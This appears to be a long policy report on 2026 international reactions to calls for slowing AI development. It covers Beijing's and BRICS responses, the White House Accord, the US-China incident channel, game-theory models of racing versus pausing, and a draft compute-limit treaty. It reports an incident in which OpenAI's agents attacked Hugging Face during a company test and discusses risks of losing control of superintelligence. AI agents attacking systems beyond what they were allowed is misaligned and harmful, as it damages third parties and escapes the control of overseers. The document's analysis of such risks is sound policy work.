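In September, China's foreign ministry rejected a slowdown. Alberto says Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", although such phrases usually come from ministry spokespeople. He also quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance.

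The complaint about technological barriers has some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps denying it the best chips, so China would be accepting both a slower pace and a permanent disadvantage. The complaint about exclusion is weaker, because talks with Beijing are one of his three steps. But his second step could let democratic countries write most of the rules among themselves and then present them to China.

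Beijing objected to an American plan, but it may still see AI as dangerous. Less than two weeks after the essay appeared, Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's public position on the danger is therefore closer to Amodei's than Trump's is.

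By 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, the leaders of India, Brazil, Russia and the other BRICS countries had agreed on the New Delhi declaration, which calls for wider access to safe and reliable AI. The declaration was a general statement, not a reply to Amodei, but it fits badly with a slowdown led by American companies.

India, Brazil and Russia would have different reasons to resist a slowdown. India's ministers mainly want to spread the use of existing models, so slower progress at the frontier would do the country little harm as long as it could still buy American AI and chips. President Lula of Brazil wants the United Nations to make the rules, and would probably accept a limit negotiated there more readily than one from Washington or San Francisco. Russia is so far behind that it would gain most if others stopped and it kept going. Vladimir Putin's claim that the latest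 AI no longer guarantees superiority might suggest that Russia would not mind if those ahead paused.

### Trump and the White House Accord

Alberto reports that Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Axios reported in mid-September that Trump considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs.

Two weeks later Trump accepted some guardrails, provided that companies build them. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

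The one-page text has four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
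- An independent outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer responds directly to incidents like the one in July, and it is more useful than certification before release because it covers models in training. The third resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but he wants people inside the company all the time, while a yearly visit from an auditor might satisfy the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government auditor or a common testing method. Companies can therefore choose their own auditor and, at least at first, their own testing method. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

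The accord creates no new legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", though the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That seems fair, since the signatories promised to monitor their models more closely but said nothing about slowing development.

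A few American politicians want much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Her party did not control Congress, and the president had already ruled out such measures.

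### Two accounts of one dialogue

The United States and China have made more progress on talking to each other than on slowing down. Their first official AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on a new channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan reports that the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

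After the summit, the two governments published separate accounts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same dialogue, timetable and channel, but calls the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

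The disagreement about the name has little practical effect, because both governments mean AI in general. Four days later, Trump added some uncertainty by ordering federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which the United States had not yet defined when it agreed to a channel for "SI incidents". He gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

A bigger gap is that the White House didn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the published accounts, the two governments have agreed to talk about risks and set up a line of communication, but neither has promised to report a particular event, share evidence or hold back a model.

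Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A leader warned of a missile can ask the other leader whether he launched it, but a leader asked about an attack by AI agents may not know the answer. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. If those agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, it would have taken about a week before Washington could tell Beijing that an American company's test had gone wrong. Chinese officials might meanwhile have blamed the American government for the attack.

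The channel's speed therefore depends on how quickly companies report problems. Under the White House Accord, problems go to a company's own board, which could decide to keep them private. If companies had to tell the government within hours, the channel would be far more useful, and neither country would have to slow down.

Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, took the same position on these talks. He wrote that the United States supports dialogue but rejects any "globalist scheme of control". He would probably reject a binding limit on training, however it was worded.

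### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies hosted by China. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" in the September text as this meeting. If that reading is correct, the dialogue has so far consisted mostly of the two leaders discussing AI among other subjects.

They reached one new understanding. VOA reports that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government put this into a written statement after the talks, so the only public source for it is Bessent, who runs the US Treasury rather than the armed forces.

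Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published it, and China's summary of the meeting repeated it. Both governments could accept this easily, because few people make that decision and neither government wanted a machine to make it. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022.

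| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | written summaries by both governments | written accounts by both governments | spoken, known through Bessent |
| Subject | use of nuclear weapons | risks, benefits and incidents of AI | military decisions that use AI |
| Promise | humans control the decision | hold talks, open a channel | humans are always involved |
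| Means of checking | none | none announced | none announced |
| Limit on training stronger models | none | none | none |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the one in Lima, but its requirements are much less clear. Armies could use AI thousands of times a day to choose targets, plan supplies and read intelligence. If a system proposes 20 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has three minutes to examine each. At 200 an hour, the officer has 18 seconds. A person is "involved" in both cases, but in the second the officer can do little more than approve what the system proposes.

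Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supports the principle but that the two sides need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Any serious requirement for human judgement would take away part of that advantage, so each side would have a reason to interpret the promise loosely in a war.

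The understanding also does not address the danger that Amodei and the July signatories described. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company's test, with no army involved. Even if the United States and China keep their promise, their laboratories could still build AI that nobody can control.

Trump's language in Shenzhen was a little more cautious than before. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful". In the same remarks he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Neither summit produced an agreement to slow development.

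### Whether self-interest refutes the warnings

Critics in several countries responded to the calls by asking who would benefit. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that audits and regulation would burden new companies far more than established ones, and that an alliance of the leading companies would amount to a cartel.

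These critics are right that Anthropic could gain. That makes Amodei's word less reliable, but it doesn't settle whether AI agents are dangerous. Evidence that doesn't depend on his word is more useful for judging that. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. The incident embarrassed OpenAI and, according to Altman, forced it to pause training. In September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Companies sometimes exaggerate the power of their products, but they are unlikely to attack another business and cancel a flagship product in order to do so.

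Some of the people giving warnings also had money at stake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares vested. Most of the letter's signatories did not give up shares in this way, and many own shares that could gain or lose value in a slowdown, depending on its terms.

The charge of self-interest applies more strongly to the remedies. If the leading companies choose the evaluators, define what is dangerous and get an exemption from competition law, they could write rules that suit them. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, called this "regulatory capture". The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, the research group that investigated the July attack, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose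 co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and Accenture may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing the contract.

The cost supports the critics' point about smaller companies. Accenture's fee works out at $200 million a year, more than a sixth of the revenue Mistral expects by the end of 2026. A smaller company would probably need a smaller audit, but not in exact proportion to its size. Governments could address both problems by appointing the evaluators themselves and charging companies according to revenue. Karpf's objection lends some support to this approach, since he accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

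Whether Lescure's complaint about "everyone behind them" is right depends on the kind of limit. Amodei's proposal is aimed at frontier companies. If it capped how capable a model may be, the leaders would reach the cap first. Mistral, whose Large 4 is far behind the best American models, would have plenty of room to improve before reaching it, so the leaders would lose their advantage. If governments instead slowed every company by the same proportion, the ranking would stay roughly as it is, and Lescure would be right.

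Those who refuse to slow down also have interests at stake. Mistral had closed its record funding round four days before Amodei's essay appeared, and investors who had just paid for growth would not have welcomed a promise to slow down. Mensch also told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that his next model would close the gap "very significantly". Large 4 came out a week later and remains far behind on independent tests. China gains if American laboratories slow down and it doesn't. Trump has tied his presidency to American leadership in AI.

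Nearly everyone's argument serves their own interests, including Mistral's case for carrying on, so self-interest alone is not a reason to dismiss one. A fairer test is whether people support measures that go against their own interests. Anthropic let in outside evaluators without requiring its rivals to do the same, but it has not offered to slow down alone, and it has dropped its earlier promise to pause. Mistral could show that it objects only to entrenched leaders by accepting outside evaluators for its own models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has already taken a similar position. After American agents broke into his company, he said that it was time to accelerate, but he also endorsed independent evaluators inside AI companies.

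## When racing or stopping serves a country's interest: the formal models

Governments refused to slow down in 2026 largely because they expected a slowdown to help others. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a way to test that reasoning. In several models of the AI race, stopping can serve a country's own interest if it fears a catastrophe enough and trusts its rival to stop too. The amount of fear and trust required depends on assumptions that only partly fit the United States and China.

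### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

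A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when

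s = Δ ÷ e.

This level, capped at 1, is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. With the same lead and e = 1, it chooses s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With this lead, it can choose complete safety only if e is 0.2 or less.

The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, since doubling the lead, Δ, doubles the leader's safety. But halving the hostility, e, has the same effect. A policy that lengthens the lead by denying a rival chips could also make the two countries more hostile, and the leader would then gain less safety than it expected.

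### More teams and more knowledge

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. More surprisingly, knowledge also makes it more dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with e = 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
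|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals gains little by cutting its precautions slightly, because a small cut changes who wins only if a rival happens to be very close. But a leader that can see a rival just behind it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

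There are exceptions. If enmity is low and capabilities vary little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams then take safety risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Real laboratories are close to the bottom row of the table, since public tests rank new models soon after release. That seems to weaken the case for the United States and China telling each other more, although to keep an agreement, a country needs to know whether its rival is complying, which is different from knowing how good the rival's best model is.

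The larger problem with using this model to judge a pause is that no team in it can stop. Teams choose only how carefully to race, and one of them always builds the AI.

### How much danger makes a pause worth keeping

Suppose instead that two countries have agreed to stop, and each expects the other to comply. A country that breaks the agreement gains W if all goes well, but with probability p it causes a catastrophe that costs it C. Keeping the agreement is worth P. The country should keep it when P is greater than (1 − p) × W − p × C, or

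p > (W − P) ÷ (W + C).

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that W is 100 and C is 1,000. If keeping the pause is worth 60, the country keeps it when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 40 ÷ 1,100, or 3.6%. If keeping it is worth only 20, the threshold rises to 80 ÷ 1,100, or 7.3%.

A leader might well value a pause (P) at 60 and a follower at 20, because the leader keeps the best models and the revenue they bring, while the follower stays in second place as long as the pause lasts. The follower may therefore need to be twice as alarmed as the leader before it agrees. In these terms, China's complaint that Amodei's plan would make its disadvantage permanent means that its P is too low. An offer that raised the follower's P from 20 to 60 would lower its threshold for agreeing to the leader's level.

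But the follower's poor chances of winning make it less willing to break a pause. The 7.3% threshold assumes that a country that breaks the pause is certain to get the prize, barring catastrophe. Suppose instead that breaking it only restarts the race, which the follower has a 30% chance of winning, and that the loser gets nothing. The follower's expected prize is then 30, and its threshold falls to 10 ÷ 1,030, or about 1%. With a 20% chance of winning, it gains nothing by breaking the pause even if AI is perfectly safe. A leader with a 70% chance would have a threshold of 10 ÷ 1,070, also about 1%. In this example, the follower must see a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe than the leader before it will keep the pause only if it thinks it can cheat successfully, for instance by training in secret until it is too late for the leader to respond.

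*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses the same kind of threshold but sets the value of a pause at zero. A 10% risk of losing control is then enough to make an agreement possible if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety restrictions, who thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate afterwards. He concludes that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By the essay's formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that someone who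 thinks the winner will control an enormous future could value winning that highly. Few governments are likely to reason that way, but the result depends heavily on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of winning, which nobody can measure.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The threshold determines a country's best choice if its rival keeps the pause. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma believe that each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises not to race are not credible in such a game, because each side gains by breaking them.

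Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race as a trust dilemma instead. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. These are the payoffs to one country in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Both countries holding back is stable, because a country that raced alone would get 2 instead of 10. Both racing is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

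With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect. But the threshold is this low partly because falling behind does so little harm in their example. If holding back against a racing rival were worth −10 instead of 0, the country would need to be at least 58% sure that its rival would hold back. Fear of being left behind thus makes an agreement harder to reach, though not impossible.

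Which game the countries are in depends on the stakes, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for it. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the extra danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than half. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when

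(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > shared cost.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 10, but if it is 30, both can stay at the normal pace as long as they trust each other.

Their paper also covers countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone still gains 14 in the year of arrival. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, restraint is stable when the normal pace brings at least 1.6 more in yearly benefits than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to bring at least 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to agree early. This is also a problem for Amodei's view that slowing down makes more sense now than it did in 2023, because the temptation to break an agreement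 has grown too.

### Roussel's model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to find the point at which self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once between racing and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winning state raced and zero if it paused.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything or more if the loser shares some of the benefits. A catastrophe harms both states equally, and the harm can be much greater than 1. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, which states race, and how uncertain the technology is. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state has an 82% chance at the lower level of uncertainty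 in the paper.

Pausing pays when the cost of catastrophe is high enough to outweigh this advantage. For a race in which the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give these ranges for the cost, as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Either, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
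| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the bottom row, the leader will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks. The follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but racing while the leader pauses would raise that to 38%. A reckless follower could therefore catch up with a responsible leader. When the states are equal, a joint pause becomes possible at 1.6. Either greater uncertainty about the technology or a smaller advantage for the winner roughly halves that threshold.

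These thresholds are low enough that two governments would both pause at any of these gaps if they accepted the 15% figure and thought extinction was ten times as bad as winning is good. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, but a follower 0.1 or 0.2 behind would pause only if it expected the leader to pause too.

The result is less encouraging than it looks because of what "pause" means in this model. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but more slowly and with no risk. The leader probably wins, and the follower keeps some chance. States would find it harder to accept a moratorium in the usual sense, under which nobody builds superintelligence for an unknown number of years. The model also assumes that a little more time would make superintelligence completely safe, which nobody knows to be true.

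Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Governments may believe the risk is much smaller.

The paper also presents evidence that fear of losing control is rising and that a moratorium is becoming more likely as a result. Much of the evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked, and the first AI summits, which focused more on extreme risks than the later ones did. The letter from laboratory employees in July 2026, published after the paper, is better evidence of growing alarm, though among developers rather than governments. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

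### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race and ask what else those beliefs imply. The main belief is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove that superintelligence would be decisive or dangerous.

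If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid that only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding a project of that size would be very difficult. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, since leaks would let China keep up, but preventing them would give China more reason to attack.

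If AI could give one country a decisive military lead, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers. It would have to improve very quickly to provide that lead, so its makers would have little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

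The argument works well against someone who is sure that superintelligence will decide who rules the world. It is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but temporary advantage, because China would then have less reason to attack and the United States would still have some reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show that a country may build a dangerous system even when it recognizes the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10%.

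Rendall and colleagues, whose paper on the triple risk of a race appeared in October 2026, make a related argument without a formal model. They are less sure that China would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and no nuclear power has an easy way to destroy another's AI programme. A visible, rapid acceleration of a rival's AI could change that, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. Disbelief in superintelligence also makes leaders careless about losing control of it.

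The models also suggest that countries have a reason to share safety methods whether they race or pause, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union on preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help even without a treaty, but it could also weaken a pause. In the earlier illustration, the leading country keeps the agreement when the risk is 5% but would break it if the risk fell below 3.6%. If shared research cut the risk to 3%, the country would break the agreement and run a 3% risk that the pause had avoided.

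### Countries as single actors

The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the only one that doesn't require countries to be the decision-makers, since its teams could also be companies. This makes it a better fit for frontier AI development, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry about one another at least as much as about China. If companies are the competitors, a pause agreed between two governments would have to restrain several teams, each with its own reasons to continue.

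In the other models, each country has one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that American policy also depends on the contest between two parties and on elections every four years. A pause whose benefits come after ten years may do little for a president who leaves office in two. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't look like the policy of a country that consistently wants to race.

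The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about could put a country's interest in conflict with its leaders' interest. If an advanced AI system would give a few people control over everyone else, most citizens should count that as a harm. But the people who decide whether to build it may be among those few, and they could benefit.

### Shared beliefs about the danger

Most of these models assume that both countries have the same estimate of the risk. Under the illustrative threshold, a pause would hold if both put the risk at 10%, but it fails if the United States puts it at 1% and China at 10%. A country that breaks the pause endangers everyone, so the less worried government decides whether both countries take the risk.

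A government also has to guess what its rival believes. Xi's statements about human control and Trump's dismissals of the danger may not reveal what either would do. If Chinese officials concluded that Washington wasn't worried, they would expect it to race, and in a trust dilemma they should then race too. Katzke and Futerman think two rational governments could trust each other almost without checks, because each would know that cheating made no sense for the other. But both would first have to accept the same account of the danger.

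According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of doom at 10% or more. That is above both thresholds in the illustration, but neither man controls American policy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation, but governments would have to believe in those risks before changing policy.

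### A prize for one winner

Most of the incentive to race in these models comes from the difference in value between first and second place. The evidence so far suggests that this difference is smaller than in the models' most extreme cases. Followers have trailed by months, downloaded good AI models for free and learned from the leaders' outputs. If second place were worth 80 instead of 20 in the example from Abraham and colleagues, accelerating alone would gain a country 6 instead of 24, and a much smaller shared danger would make restraint stable. They add that coming second might even be better if the follower can learn from the leader's expensive mistakes.

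Superintelligence could differ from today's AI models because a small lead might grow quickly once AI does most of the research. Even then, the winner might not keep its advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite doubts that superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal, and note that spies might steal the superintelligent system.

A smaller prize can come with a larger total risk. Most of these models end when the first country succeeds, so only the winner's carelessness matters in them. But if the loser can carry on and build its own superintelligence, the world faces a second risk of losing control. If each attempt carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is 19%, assuming the risks are independent and the first system doesn't prevent the second. A country that expects others to follow within months has less to gain from being first and more reason to want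 an agreement that covers the followers too.

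## Proposed agreements and joint projects

A real pause needs a definition of what has to stop, inspectors who can check it, and a way to deal with countries that cheat or never sign. In the formal models, a country simply chooses to pause. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge and leave France, India, Russia and most others to comply. Two other proposals assume there will be no such treaty. In one, mid-sized countries would build frontier models together. In the other, rival powers would hold one another back by threatening to sabotage data centres.

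### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want countries to stop advancing general AI until people know how to keep superintelligence under control, which could take decades. (David Abecassis, the second author, is not the Abecassis of the Oxford memo.) Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so the draft limits computation instead:

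- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques.
- Developers may add at most 10²³ operations of further training to a model that already exists.
- Smaller runs need no permission, and people can keep using existing models.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek V3, from 2024, took more than three times the maximum computing power, and Mistral's cluster for Large 4 would reach the maximum in about three days. India's Sarvam could still train a model like its 105B on up to 16 trillion tokens, because the model uses few of its parameters for each token. But Sarvam would need permission, as would a developer training a 5-billion-parameter model on more than about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the tokens DeepSeek used for V3.

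The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make a fixed limit useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is close to the size of V4-Pro's training run. The draft bans work on better training methods for general models, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Self-driving cars, medical AI and similar applications stay legal.

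Inspectors could interview the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Finding and watching the chips

Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. For most sizes, the deadline for registering a cluster is close to the time it would need to break the limit:

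| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Authorities would search for chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with technicians. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find but aren't sure about clusters of 1,000.

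China's computing power is the hardest to verify, and estimates of it differ by a factor of more than eight. Intelligence agencies know more than researchers who rely on public data, but China could still leave many of its smuggled chips undeclared.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are being used for. Training usually requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can hinder training while still allowing finished models to run. Reinforcement learning weakens this method, because a model like R1 spends much of its training generating answers, which resembles ordinary use. Chips with a built-in way to prove what they are being used for would be better, but Scher and colleagues think these are two to five years away, and inspectors would have to be on site until then.

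### Who would enforce the treaty

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Penalties would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that never signed the agreement, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

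The consensus rule is a serious weakness. Surprise inspections need the Council's approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat of an attack.

### How long a partial pause would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They cite a 2025 comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis.

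The first estimate still looks about right, since most lags measured in 2026 are between three and seven months. Chinese laboratories could keep distilling American models until they caught up. They would then have no stronger models to distill, so their progress might slow just as they took the lead.

The second estimate depends on how the next developer in line, France, catches up. Training a model from scratch would take it a long time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the 2025 model on which the Oxford memo bases its cost projections, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the leading training runs of 2026 were 2.4 times as large, in line with the memo's growth rate for costs, they took about 1.2 × 10²⁷. Mistral would need ten years to do a run of that size on its 3,800 chips. With the 200 megawatts of capacity it plans to have by the end of 2027, it would need four to five months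 and could finish in spring 2028, about a year and a half after a pause that began in December 2026. Experiments and failed runs would take additional time.

Better methods could cut the computation needed by two-thirds within a year. Mistral could also start from a Chinese open-weight model instead of its own. If Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as promised, starting from that model would close more than half of Mistral's gap with the American leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

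The Emirates could have the hardware sooner. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would take about 14 months to complete a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, and the full first stage of Stargate UAE would take less than five. But the Emirates would also need American consent and better researchers.

An unenforced pause by the United States and China would probably last one to two years before someone else matched the models of late 2026. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to build superintelligence.

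### What France and the BRICS countries would have to do

France would have to open Mistral's data centres and Campus AI to foreign inspectors. Mistral could keep selling Large 4 but would not be allowed to train a successor of the same size. The gigawatt that Macron wants could still run existing models. EFAI, the new European laboratory, would have to drop any research into better training methods for general models, and the planned European chip centre would not be allowed to design more efficient AI chips. France would also start without a seat on the Council.

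China would have a seat and a veto. The ban on research into chipmaking would keep it behind TSMC, which Beijing would find hard to accept after a decade of trying to catch up. In return, the draft presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved, so American controls on chip exports to China would largely end. In the formal models, this makes a pause more valuable to the follower, here China.

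Access to chips could also attract Brazil and South Africa, which train no models near the limit, because countries outside the treaty would normally be refused chips. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so it has experience with inspections of this kind.

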